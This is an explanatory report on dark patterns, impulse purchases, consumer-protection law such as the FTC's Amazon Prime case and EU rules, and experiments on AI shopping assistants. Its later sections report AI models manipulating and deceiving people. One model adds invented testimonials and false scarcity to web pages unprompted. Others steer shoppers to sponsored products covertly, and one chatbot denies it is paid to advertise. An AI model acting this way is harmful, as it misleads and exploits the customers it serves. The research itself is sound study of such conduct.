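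Guo and colleagues added dark patterns to 55 live websites and watched 29 people complete assigned tasks on them. Most participants did not notice the changes. Participants avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided shaming buttons and fake social proof, such as invented reviews, more than 85% of the time. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), another set of web tasks, dark patterns worked on people 31% of the time on average, and on AI agents more than twice as often.

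People may therefore resist shaming buttons better than preselected extras. Mathur and colleagues found shaming buttons on 164 websites and preselected extras on only a few. The evidence for this difference in resistance is weak, however, because it comes from 29 people doing assigned tasks, and someone told to order a pizza has little reason to feel ashamed of declining a newsletter.

### Dark patterns that nobody asked for

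A shop owner can now get dark patterns without knowing what they are. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build web pages for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half made a product page and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT twice for improvements that would sell more of the shop's own shoe or bring in more subscribers. The researchers excluded sessions in which someone named a design element, told ChatGPT how to change one, or used words such as "force".

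Six of the 20 first versions ChatGPT produced contained a dark pattern. After two rounds of requests, all 20 did, with an average of five each and a maximum of nine. The final pages included 18 discounts with no basis, 11 limited-time messages, 11 invented testimonials and seven low-stock notices. ChatGPT told one participant that it was using "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof", but it gave no warning about the finished pages. Only four participants raised concerns when asked.

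Some of the falsehoods were hard to avoid, because an imaginary shop has no customers to quote or stock to count. But ChatGPT would not have known a real shop's stock either, unless the owner supplied it. An owner who pasted the code into a live site would have been publishing false notices, perhaps without realising it. Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition requires the designer to act knowingly, so it is unclear whether these notices would be dark patterns, though a customer would lose the same money either way.

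Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, repeated the test with 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as baskets and deal banners, made by four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They put the shop's priorities in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, which users normally don't see. At least one deceptive design appeared in 52.5% of the parts with no priorities stated, and in 68.3% with nine commercial goals, such as maximising the average order. Instructions to make the page easy to use lowered the figure only to 46.7%, and that drop from 52.5% could be due to chance.

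These percentages depend on a broad definition. About a fifth of the deceptive designs that Chen and colleagues counted were uses of colour to encourage action, such as a bright red button, and all 72 deal banners qualified as deceptive. The models often explained the red as a way to "create urgency or excitement", but a shopper who clicks a red button may know exactly what the button does. Commercial goals mainly added more visual emphasis and hidden information, not more false urgency or social pressure. The increase from 52.5% to 68.3% is more informative than either figure alone, because the researchers applied the same definition to both. It suggests that ordinary sales targets lead a model to put pressure on customers. Both studies used models older than those in use in late 2026 and tested web pages, not conversations.

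### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and exploitation

Suppose a man is looking at raincoats on a shop's website. The shop persuades him if it gives him reasons he can weigh, such as that one coat has sealed seams and another doesn't. Persuasion can be enthusiastic and one-sided, as long as it leaves the judgement to him. The shop nudges him if it arranges the options so that he is more likely to pick one, for instance by listing waterproof coats first in a rainy week, while keeping the others available and about as easy to pick.

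A nudge can serve the customer or the shop. A preselected extra has the form of a nudge because customers can remove it with one click, but it relies on some of them not noticing it. Judging it requires knowing why people end up with the extra, since preselecting something most of them would have chosen anyway saves them a click.

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, as a fake countdown timer or a confusing double negative does. It need not hurt anyone. A friend might lie about a shop's closing time to get a man to finally buy the coat he has needed for two winters. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of somebody's weakness for gain, and it can be done without saying anything false. A shop that knows a customer cannot stop buying coats can exploit him by continuing to show him real coats at real prices.

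Dark patterns and the exploitation of impulse overlap only in part. A false countdown timer can be both. Drip pricing and preselected insurance are dark patterns, but they rely on mistaken beliefs, wasted effort and inattention, and the buyer may feel no urge at all. The fairly plain problem with both practices is that they stop people from knowing what they are agreeing to pay. It is harder to explain what is wrong with selling to an urge when the buyer knows everything relevant.

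### The argument against exploiting impulse

The argument has three premises:

1. The seller gets a person to buy by acting on a momentary urge.
2. The person would reject the purchase on reflection.
3. The seller profits from the gap between the urge and the reflection.

The conclusion that the seller does wrong also depends on the principle that it is wrong to make money by getting people to act against their own considered judgement. The usual defence of trade supports this principle. Selling is normally good for both sides because the buyer would rather have the product than the money. If the buyer would rather have the money as soon as the urge passes, that defence doesn't apply, and the sale has only moved money from one person to another. Anyone who thinks that consent at the moment of payment is enough to justify a sale will reject the principle, and can then accept all three premises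 without concluding that the seller does wrong.

The third premise needs its own test, because sellers profit from nearly every sale. One test is whether the seller would lose money if customers could decide the next morning instead. A shop that would still sell as many coats does not profit from the gap, even if its customers were excited when they bought.

Suppose a woman has been looking at a coat for a week when a true low-stock notice tells her that two are left. She may well feel an urge to buy, as Sin and colleagues' participants did to a small degree. But the notice also gives her a reason to buy, since she could lose the coat by waiting. If she wanted it anyway, the second premise fails and the shop has done her a service. The next-morning test misleads here because the shop might lose the sale only by running out of coats.

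But if she had no interest in the coat until she learned that it was nearly gone, the notice may have created a desire that will not last until the parcel arrives. A shop can also choose which truths to tell. Mathur and colleagues found one site that showed "Only X left" on nearly everything it sold, and a seller could make such a notice true by listing only two coats at a time from a full warehouse. So true notices are usually, but not always, persuasion.

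Sweets at the till easily satisfy the first premise, since shops put them there to tempt people who are waiting. The second premise is in doubt. When British supermarkets removed the sweets from the till, households bought fewer small packs than forecast. Many customers therefore did not want them enough to fetch them from the aisle, which is some evidence of a weak preference. But people can be glad of a chocolate bar that they would not have walked back for.

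The shop cannot tell which customers will regret buying, so it makes everyone the same offer. Suppose 100 people buy a bar from a display of sweets and 30 would reject the purchase on reflection. The shop takes advantage of those 30 people's urges and gives the other 70 something they are happy to have. If all 30 changed their minds, the display would still sell 70 bars and would probably still be worth the space. If 90 would reject the purchase, most of the display's sales would be ones that customers regret. It therefore makes sense to judge the display as a policy, by how many people regret buying and how much they lose, rather than sale by sale. Nobody knows what proportion of people who buy sweets this way regret it.

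The argument needs its second premise because some impulse purchases are welcome. A woman leaving a hospital after good news about her father, for example, smells fresh pastries at a kiosk and buys one. The urge was sudden, and the kiosk's owner put the oven near the door so that people would feel it. But she would have approved of the purchase that morning and is still glad of it that evening. The owner has nothing to exploit, because there is no gap between her urge and what she wants on reflection. Appealing to a customer's urge cannot be wrong in itself, since that would make it wrong for a baker to leave a window open.

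The last case is a discount sent late at night to someone known to overspend. A clothes shop's records show that a customer buys most after 11 p.m., returns much of what he buys, and has written to ask for a limit on his account. At 11:30 p.m. the shop offers him a $100 coat for $60. The price is real and nothing in the message is false.

All three premises probably hold. The shop is aiming at his urge, and his request for a limit is evidence of what he thinks on reflection. The shop had no reason to wait until night unless the message would sell more coats then than at ten in the morning. The discount doesn't repair the harm, because it saves him $40 only if he would have bought the coat at full price. Otherwise, the purchase costs him $60. He might need a winter coat, in which case this sale would be fine, but a shop that selects people because they overspend has good reason to expect that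 many of them will regret what they buy.

Of the four sellers, only this one knows much about an individual buyer's considered judgement. A shopping assistant could often have more information, because people tell chatbots about their debts and resolutions. If a user says on Monday that she is trying to stop buying clothes, an assistant that offers her a coat on Thursday night already has her considered judgement in her own words.

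### Is the calmer judgement the better one?

People often enjoy what they buy on impulse. This limits the argument's reach, because a purchase that the buyer endorses on reflection doesn't satisfy the second premise. But people can enjoy a thing without thinking it was worth the money. The theatre-goer in the earlier example got 30 worth of pleasure from a ticket that cost 40, so they could have a lovely evening and still be right to wish they had stayed at home.

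The objection is stronger against banning a practice than against calling some uses of it wrong. Removing sweets from every till takes a small pleasure from the people who would have enjoyed them, who may be the majority. If 70 people each gain 1 from a bar and 30 each lose 2, the display does slightly more good than harm (70 − 60 = 10). If the 30 each lose 5 instead, because the product is a coat and the money was for rent, it does far more harm than good (70 − 150 = −80). Even in the first case, the 30 have a complaint against a seller who could easily have left them alone.

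A deeper objection is that people do not always judge better on reflection. Some are too strict with themselves. A widower who decides every Sunday that flowers are a waste of money may be wrong, and the bunch he buys on a whim may be the best thing in his week. When calm, people also underestimate how hungry, tired or lonely they will be later. Their considered judgments can also change over time. The widower might reject the flowers the day before he buys them, approve of them the day after, and reject them again when the bank statement comes. Later approval can also be unreliable, since people may talk themselves into liking what they have already paid for.

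These points weaken the second premise in some cases but do not refute it. When a person rejects a purchase both before and after making it, informed and under no pressure, there is little reason to side with the judgement they made in the few minutes between. When the earlier and later judgements conflict, as with the flowers, it is unclear whether the seller has exploited anyone. The widower's case also does not support the late-night discount. His impulses may be wiser than his plans, but the clothes shop chose half past eleven because its customer spends the most then, not because it had concluded the same about him. The shop also has a financial interest in treating his late-night choices as what he really wants. Someone who asks for a spending limit has already said which of their judgements they want to prevail.

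Others put the responsibility on the buyer. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, describes sceptics of regulation who hold that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. That seems largely right for some designs, such as the shaming buttons that Guo and colleagues' participants clicked past. But those participants did much worse with designs they were less likely to notice, and on StubHub even experienced customers paid more when the fee appeared late. Self-protection is also a weak answer for the man with the late-night discount. He knew his weakness and asked for a limit to protect himself, but the shop used what it had learned about him to sell him a coat.

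## Consent at the checkout: laws and enforcement

A purchase binds the buyer even if they later regret it. Under ordinary contract law, the seller must give fair notice of the terms, and the buyer must do something, such as clicking a button, that a reasonable person would take as agreement. The buyer's mood and the time they spent deciding make no difference. Consumer law adds requirements about what the buyer must see first, how the seller words the button and how the buyer can cancel. The man who bought a discounted coat at 11:30 p.m. gave valid consent under contract law and, in most places, under consumer law.

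Consent is more doubtful with subscriptions, because the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to further charges, an arrangement lawyers call a negative option. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, traces the main American law on it to offers that shoppers saw just after paying. Three companies signed people up to membership clubs on a page shown after checkout, and got the card number from the shop instead of asking the customer for it. The sign-ups brought in more than $1 billion, and between 2006 and 2008 customers made 1.4 million requests to reverse the charges.

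Congress responded in 2010 with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). The act banned passing on card numbers in this way and set three conditions for online negative options. The seller must clearly disclose all the important terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get express informed consent before charging the customer, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces ROSCA alongside an older, broader ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

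### The Amazon Prime screens

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon under both laws over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other benefits, which cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) alleged that Amazon had knowingly signed up millions of people who did not mean to join.

Many people joined Amazon Prime while buying something else. In 2018, a shopper could be shown a full page about delivery during checkout that they could not skip. Clicking a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper did not complete the purchase. To refuse, they had to click a smaller blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". A box under the orange button mentioned Prime, but the monthly price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom of the page.

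Another page listed delivery options with the Prime trial already selected. The FTC alleged that this option enrolled people, though the court later found that it only led to a further sign-up page. The final page offered Prime again, as a button and as a delivery option, to shoppers who had avoided it until then. If they clicked the button on a phone, Amazon added a Prime trial to the order at $0.00, and they had to change its quantity from 1 to 0 to remove it.

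In October 2022 Amazon replaced this sequence with a single page and dropped the preselected option. The FTC alleged that new customers who had refused Prime still saw three more invitations before they could place their order.

These screens contain several of the designs that Mathur and colleagues counted, including a refusal option worded to shame the shopper. An orange button that offers free shipping without mentioning a subscription is probably harder to guard against than the shaming wording.

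The FTC also relied on Amazon's internal documents. In one memo, Amazon allegedly rejected clearer wording because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. According to the complaint, an executive told staff at a June 2019 meeting not to fix accidental sign-ups unless they could do so without losing subscribers. Several employees later testified that only a small number of people joined by accident. Amazon's own estimates are blacked out in the public version of the complaint, so readers cannot use it to determine how common accidental sign-ups were.

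Amazon's internal name for the Prime cancellation process was Iliad, after Homer's long poem. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law* quotes the FTC's description of the process as "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option". Joining took one or two clicks. Members could join through Amazon's Fire TV but could not cancel there. In March 2023, under pressure from regulators, Amazon introduced a shorter cancellation process in the United States.

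### What the judge decided

On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled on the points that he thought no reasonable jury could dispute. His *Order* (2025) first rejected Amazon's argument that ROSCA did not apply to Prime. Amazon said that members accepted its offer once, by clicking, and then only paid what they had agreed to. Chun held that each renewal was in effect a new agreement, because members could cancel at any time, and that Amazon inferred this agreement from their silence.

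Chun then found that Amazon had broken ROSCA's first condition, which requires a seller to disclose the terms before obtaining billing information. The shopper chose a card to pay for the kettle, and only the next page disclosed the terms of Prime, which Amazon would later charge to the same card. Amazon replied that it got permission to use the card for Prime after showing the terms, but by then it already had the billing information. According to Chun, a shop may offer to fill in a saved card number if it does so after customers have seen the terms.

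This part of the ruling concerns the order of the pages, so it would apply even to a customer who read everything and wanted Prime. It creates a problem for any shop that sells subscriptions to customers whose card details it already has, and a buying agent with a saved card would be in the same position.

Chun left the other questions to a jury: whether Amazon disclosed the terms clearly, whether customers gave informed consent and whether cancelling was simple. The FTC pointed out that on the final checkout page, Amazon called Prime "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments". On another page, Amazon promised savings to shoppers whose orders already qualified for free delivery. Many people who started to cancel but did not finish used no Prime benefits over the next 90 days, which suggests they still wanted to cancel.

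Amazon's experts argued that shoppers know these designs from other websites, and that someone who sees a "No thanks" link beside an orange trial button is likely to understand what the button does. Amazon also had research in which people found and completed the cancellation process without difficulty. The two sides settled before a jury could weigh the evidence, so no court decided whether the Prime screens deceived people.

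### The $2.5 billion settlement

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025), signed on 25 September, requires Amazon to pay a $1 billion penalty and put $1.5 billion into a fund for refunds. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Eight days after a judge found that it had broken part of ROSCA, the company said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

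For ten years, Amazon must give customers a clear button for declining Prime and may not word it as a refusal of free shipping. The button for joining must mention Prime, and the sign-up page must show the price and say that the subscription renews. Members must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming. According to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*, Amazon said these terms largely matched what it had already been doing for several years, in which case the order mainly stops it from returning to its earlier practices.

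The first refunds went automatically to people who had joined through the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used Prime's benefits no more than three times in any twelve months. People who had used up to ten benefits could claim a refund if they had joined by accident or had tried and failed to cancel. The order treats low use as a sign that a person did not want the subscription. This is a sensible substitute for asking millions of people what they had intended, but it leaves out anyone who joined by accident and then got Prime delivery on a dozen orders without realizing they had subscribed.

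Each person could receive at most $51, which covers about three and a half months at $14.99 a month. Someone who unknowingly paid for a year got back less than a third, so the FTC was generous in calling this "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people. The fund averages about $43 per person. Amazon must pay out at least $1 billion of it and can keep whatever is left at the end. Claims closed on 27 July 2026, as Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement* (2026) reported, and FOX 29's *Amazon refund settlement* reported that Amazon expected to pay them late in the year.

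The full $2.5 billion settlement equals about five weeks of Prime's subscription fees, which the FTC put at $25 billion a year. If unclear screens brought in a few per cent of those fees over several years, Amazon could have made more from them than it paid to settle.

### A single button press in Fortnite

In its other large case on unwanted purchases, the FTC finalised an order in 2023 requiring Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, to pay $245 million. The FTC's complaint covered adult players as well as children, though JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* describes the case as one about manipulating children into buying things in the game.

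Fortnite players could buy outfits and other items by pressing one button, without confirming the purchase, and the button's function varied from screen to screen. The FTC alleged that people bought things while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency with a parent's saved card without the parent's approval. When customers disputed charges with their card companies, Epic, the game's maker, locked their accounts, which cut them off from everything they had already bought. Epic settled without admitting the allegations, and the order forbids it to charge people without their affirmative consent or to lock their accounts for disputing a charge.

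Most of this case concerns accidental purchases rather than impulse purchases. A confirmation screen guards against both, since it stops a player who only wanted to look at an outfit from buying it and slightly slows a child who badly wants one. One-click buying in an ordinary online shop remains legal because customers chose to switch it on and know what the button does.

### The American "click to cancel" rule

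During the Amazon case, the FTC tried to write a rule for all subscriptions. It received nearly 70 complaints a day about subscriptions in 2024, up from 42 in 2021. In October 2024 the commissioners voted three to two for a rule that would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. As Rijo recounts, trade groups for cable, home security and online advertising challenged it within days.

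On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The FTC must do this analysis when a rule's effect on the economy exceeds $100 million. The judges did not decide whether the rule was good or whether the FTC had the power to make it.

In February 2026 the FTC formally restored the earlier version of its rule, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026). That version dates from 1973 and covers only plans such as book clubs, which announce each delivery in advance and send it unless the customer objects. In March the agency started again by requesting public comments. The notice contained no draft rule, and the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026) points out that the agency asked whether a new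 rule was necessary.

Businesses still face many other laws. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that roughly 30 states have their own measures, and the FTC has kept applying the same principles through ROSCA. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer over its refill subscription and over mandatory fees left out of its advertised prices. New York City has its own rule requiring subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

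Since May 2025, an FTC rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the full price, including mandatory fees, from the start. Revealing fees late, as StubHub did in a 2015 test, would now break the rule. The rule does not cover other goods.

### European rules on the button and the page

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires online shops to show the main features of the product and the total price immediately before the customer orders. The order button must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the customer is not bound by the order.

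In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a hotel booking made through a button marked "complete booking". It held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is. Under that test, a subscription button marked "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" would be hard to defend. The directive also requires express consent to any extra payment. If a shop pre-ticks the box for insurance and the customer leaves it ticked, the customer can get that money back.

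The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers sales practices around the button. It bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling, and its blacklist includes falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. Many of the false timers that Mathur and colleagues found would be illegal under the directive, even without proof that they had affected a customer.

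Article 25 of a newer law, the Digital Services Act, adds much less to the law on checkouts than its wording suggests. It bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". But it excludes practices already covered by data protection law or by the 2005 directive, which covers most of what a business does to sell things to consumers. It also applies only to platforms that carry other people's content or offers, such as marketplaces, so it doesn't cover a shop selling its own coats. Small platforms are exempt.

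### Britain's new powers

When Britain left the EU, it kept the payment button rule and most of the EU's rules on unfair selling. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 rewrote the unfair-selling rules. Since April 2025, it has also allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to decide that a company has broken them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court. The act requires the first price a customer sees for any product to include every compulsory fee, so it is broader than the American rule on tickets and lodging.

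The CMA opened its first eight investigations under these powers in November 2025, into two ticket sites, two driving schools, a gym chain and three sellers of furniture or household appliances. It was examining whether the companies had left compulsory fees out of their headline prices, run "limited-time" sales past their advertised end, or added optional charges by default. All three practices deprive customers of accurate information or rely on their inattention. Opening an investigation does not mean the CMA has found that a company broke the law.

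The act also has rules for subscriptions, including reminders before renewal and a second chance to cancel when a free trial becomes a paid contract. The government had planned to start these rules in spring 2026 but delayed them until at least that autumn.

### Fourteen days to change one's mind

A cooling-off period lets a buyer undo a purchase after the urge has passed. In the EU and Britain, people who buy goods online have 14 days from delivery to withdraw, without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though it can make the customer pay to send the goods back. If the shop never told the customer about the right to withdraw, the period is extended by up to a year. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping. An FTC rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, but only for certain sales made at home or in temporary places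 such as hotel rooms and fairs.

Since 19 June 2026, EU shops have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. It must be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period. The customer fills in or confirms a few details, presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal, and receives an acknowledgement. This makes it easier to give notice, but somebody still has to pack the goods and send them back.

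The right helps with present bias in part, because the period starts when the goods arrive, and the excitement of ordering has usually gone by then. But present bias also discourages returns, since the effort is immediate and the refund comes later. The jacket is also already hanging in the wardrobe, so sending it back can feel like a loss.

The exceptions also cover some of the purchases that people are most likely to make on impulse. Tickets for a particular date are exempt, so the theatre-goer could not return the seat. Food that spoils quickly is also exempt, as are downloads that have already begun if the buyer has agreed to give up the right. There are good reasons for these exceptions; a theatre, for example, cannot resell a seat after the performance.

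It is hard to say how often people use the right, because many shops accept returns for longer than the law requires and have no reason to record whether a customer used the legal right or the shop's own policy. The Prime case suggests that few people will use it when nothing reminds them to act. Every new member on a free trial had 30 days to cancel at no charge, but those who did not know they had joined would not have known to cancel.

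Card companies have tackled this with reminders. Since April 2020, Visa has required businesses that offer free trials to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge, Rijo reports. Mastercard's period is three to seven days. These reminders reach people away from the checkout, when they are more likely to consider whether they want the service.

### Urges that the law leaves alone

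Nearly all these rules concern what buyers know and whether they agreed. A shop that shows the full price, labels the button properly and says nothing false can usually make the urge to buy as strong as it likes. A truthful notice that two coats are left is legal in all three places. Selling sweets at the till is also legal, except where a law such as England's restricts their placement for health reasons.

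The late-night discount is harder to judge in Europe. Under the 2005 directive, selling can be aggressive if a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance so grave that it impairs the consumer's judgement. A customer who has asked for a spending limit has told the shop about his weakness, but a court would still have to decide whether overspending late at night is grave enough. A business could reasonably reply that most adults are tired at that hour. In the United States, the FTC would have to show that the injury was substantial, that customers could not reasonably have avoided it and that benefits to others did not outweigh it. The second requirement would be difficult to meet because the customer could have closed the message.

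In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case closely related to impulse buying. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered insurance to people taking out loans, and Italy's competition authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two contracts so that borrowers could consider the insurance separately. The court accepted that cognitive biases can affect even the average consumer, but held that offering the two together was not automatically aggressive or unfair. Under the ruling, an authority can require a delay at the moment of decision only after showing that the particular practice is unfair, and only if no milder remedy would work.

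### The business case against stricter rules

Most people who keep a subscription presumably want it, and few would want a law to cancel their deliveries because they missed an email. Even the FTC regards negative options as lawful and often useful. Businesses can also argue that the checkout is a sensible place to offer a delivery membership, because shoppers can best judge what free delivery is worth to them when they have just seen a $5.99 delivery charge.

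Companies also object that stricter rules slow everyone down to protect a few. Whether the delay is justified depends on how many people make mistakes. Suppose a confirmation screen takes each of 1,000 buyers five seconds, or about 83 minutes in total. If it prevents 20 unwanted charges of $15, it saves $300, and buyers would have to value their time at more than $216 an hour for the delay to outweigh the savings. If it prevents only one, that threshold falls to about $11 an hour, and many people would rather do without the screen. This estimate leaves out the cost of redesigning the page and any purchases that buyers abandon because of the extra step but would have been glad to make.

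The alleged memo in the Amazon case about a "shock" to the business is relevant here. If Amazon would have lost many members by using clearer wording, many of them had probably joined without understanding what they were joining. But some might have been people who would have liked Prime and were put off by a longer explanation. A company could separate the two groups by showing the clearer page to a random half of its customers, then comparing how many in each half joined, used the service and requested refunds.

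## How conversational assistants steer shoppers to sponsored products

Several research groups have run randomised comparisons on AI shopping assistants. They asked people to choose a product, varied the assistant's instructions and counted how many people picked the promoted product. Most of these experiments measure whether the assistant changes which product people choose, not whether it leads them to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have, because everyone had to choose something.

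### One speaker for advice and promotion

On a search page, a sponsored suitcase appears in its own box or at the top of a list, and a shopper who knows this can scroll past it. In a conversation, the same assistant can both give advice and promote products. If it says that a suitcase would be ideal for a week in Lisbon, the shopper cannot tell whether it would have recommended that suitcase without payment. There is also no separate box for the shopper to skip or an ad blocker to remove.

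Chatbots also adapt their wording to the buyer. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) compares them with advertisements and ranked lists. A chatbot can respond to a request by promoting a more expensive alternative, ask what the buyer likes, suggest more products based on the answers, and meet each objection with a new argument. A ranked list may reflect what a customer bought last year, but it cannot respond when they say they only want the item they asked for. Werner and colleagues think the closest comparison is a human salesperson, except that one system can talk to millions of people at once.

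People also tend to treat chatbots as social partners. Zinke-Wehlmann's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* reviews 28 studies and describes how manipulative design has shifted from fixed buttons and boxes to the dialogue itself. In one of the studies, users complained that agents were pushy, mothered them, played on their emotions or became passive-aggressive. Most people click past a web page button that shames them for declining, but a chatbot can reply to the refusal.

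An assistant can steer shoppers toward a sponsored product even through the questions it asks. Suppose the sponsored suitcase is the lightest in the shop but has weak wheels. An assistant that asks how much weight matters will get an honest answer that favours this suitcase. If it never asks about wheels, the shopper may not think to mention that they will be pulling the suitcase over cobbled streets. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this possibility with simulated shoppers. The part of the system that makes the final recommendation does not know which product is sponsored and faithfully follows the shopper's answers, yet it can still choose a product that suits the shopper less well. Because the shoppers were simulated, the test cannot show how often this would work on real people.

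### A first test with two products

In an early experiment by Werner and colleagues, people chose between two products for a hypothetical purchase after talking to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers instructed the assistant to ask about preferences and subtly favour one product without lying, and they varied which product it favoured.

The share of people choosing a given product differed by about 36 percentage points depending on which product the assistant favoured. This figure compares steering toward a product with steering away from it, so the effect of steering in one direction compared with no steering is probably smaller, perhaps about half as large.

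Afterwards, 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, but noticing gave them little protection. Among those who noticed, 67% chose one of the two products when the assistant favoured it, and 37% chose it when the assistant favoured the other. Among those who did not notice, the figures were 76% and 31%. Noticing may have helped a little, or the assistant may have pushed more openly when people were harder to persuade.

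### The bookshop experiments

Salvi and colleagues made the task more like real shopping in two experiments in January and February 2026. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people the retail price instead.)

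One group used an ordinary search engine. Everyone else talked to one of five randomly assigned models, three American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. The search engine put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. Because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse for the reader than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

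One group of chat users saw the sponsored books first in a row of products, with neutral descriptions. A second group chatted with a model instructed to persuade them to choose the sponsored books. A third group used the same persuasive model, but they were warned that it would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label. The fourth group used a model instructed to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so.

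| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Identification score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
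| Chat, model told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

The identification score measures how well people could tell which books the system had promoted. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, for which books. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. When the model had plain instructions to persuade, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an overall score of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). The score was low mainly because more than three quarters of participants reported no bias.

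### What the instruction to persuade changed

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. With sponsored books listed first in both, 22.4% of search users and 26.8% of chat users chose one, a gap that could be due to chance. Telling the chat model to persuade users raised the share to 61.2%. Assuming the persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, it changed the choice of about 47% of the people who would otherwise have picked something else. Results did not differ significantly between the five models.

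Shoppers can't easily tell these two assistants apart, because both can have the same layout and sponsored products. By chance, shoppers would choose a sponsored product 20% of the time. One assistant raises that by about seven percentage points and the other by about forty. The difference comes from the assistants' instructions, which shoppers normally never see.

Telling the model to conceal its persuasion made it less effective. Its advantage over simply putting sponsored books first in the chat fell from 34.4 points to 13.8. But only 14.6% of people reported bias, not significantly more than in the chat without persuasion. A company that feared a scandal might well accept fewer sponsored sales to make its persuasion harder to detect.

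### Why the labels did so little

The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. This difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The researchers also ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so they did not randomly assign people between the two. Even a 15-point reduction would leave the labelled assistant far more effective at steering shoppers to sponsored books than one that only put them first.

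Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging what the chatbot told them. With the labels in place, the models used much the same sales techniques as before, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. About 60% of the people who had received the warning and seen the labels reported no bias. Some of them may have considered a labelled promotion fair, so this does not prove that they overlooked the promotion.

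In an earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning a weekend away. For about two thirds of them, the chatbot worked products into its answers. When someone wanted help with a portfolio website, for example, its code included a link to LinkedIn. Some participants also got an advertising disclosure, but only about half of them noticed it and just two clicked on it. Many more asked the chatbot to leave a product out. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told it was not.

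People rated chatbot answers containing undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers from a chatbot without ads. When the ads were disclosed, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep disclosures discreet.

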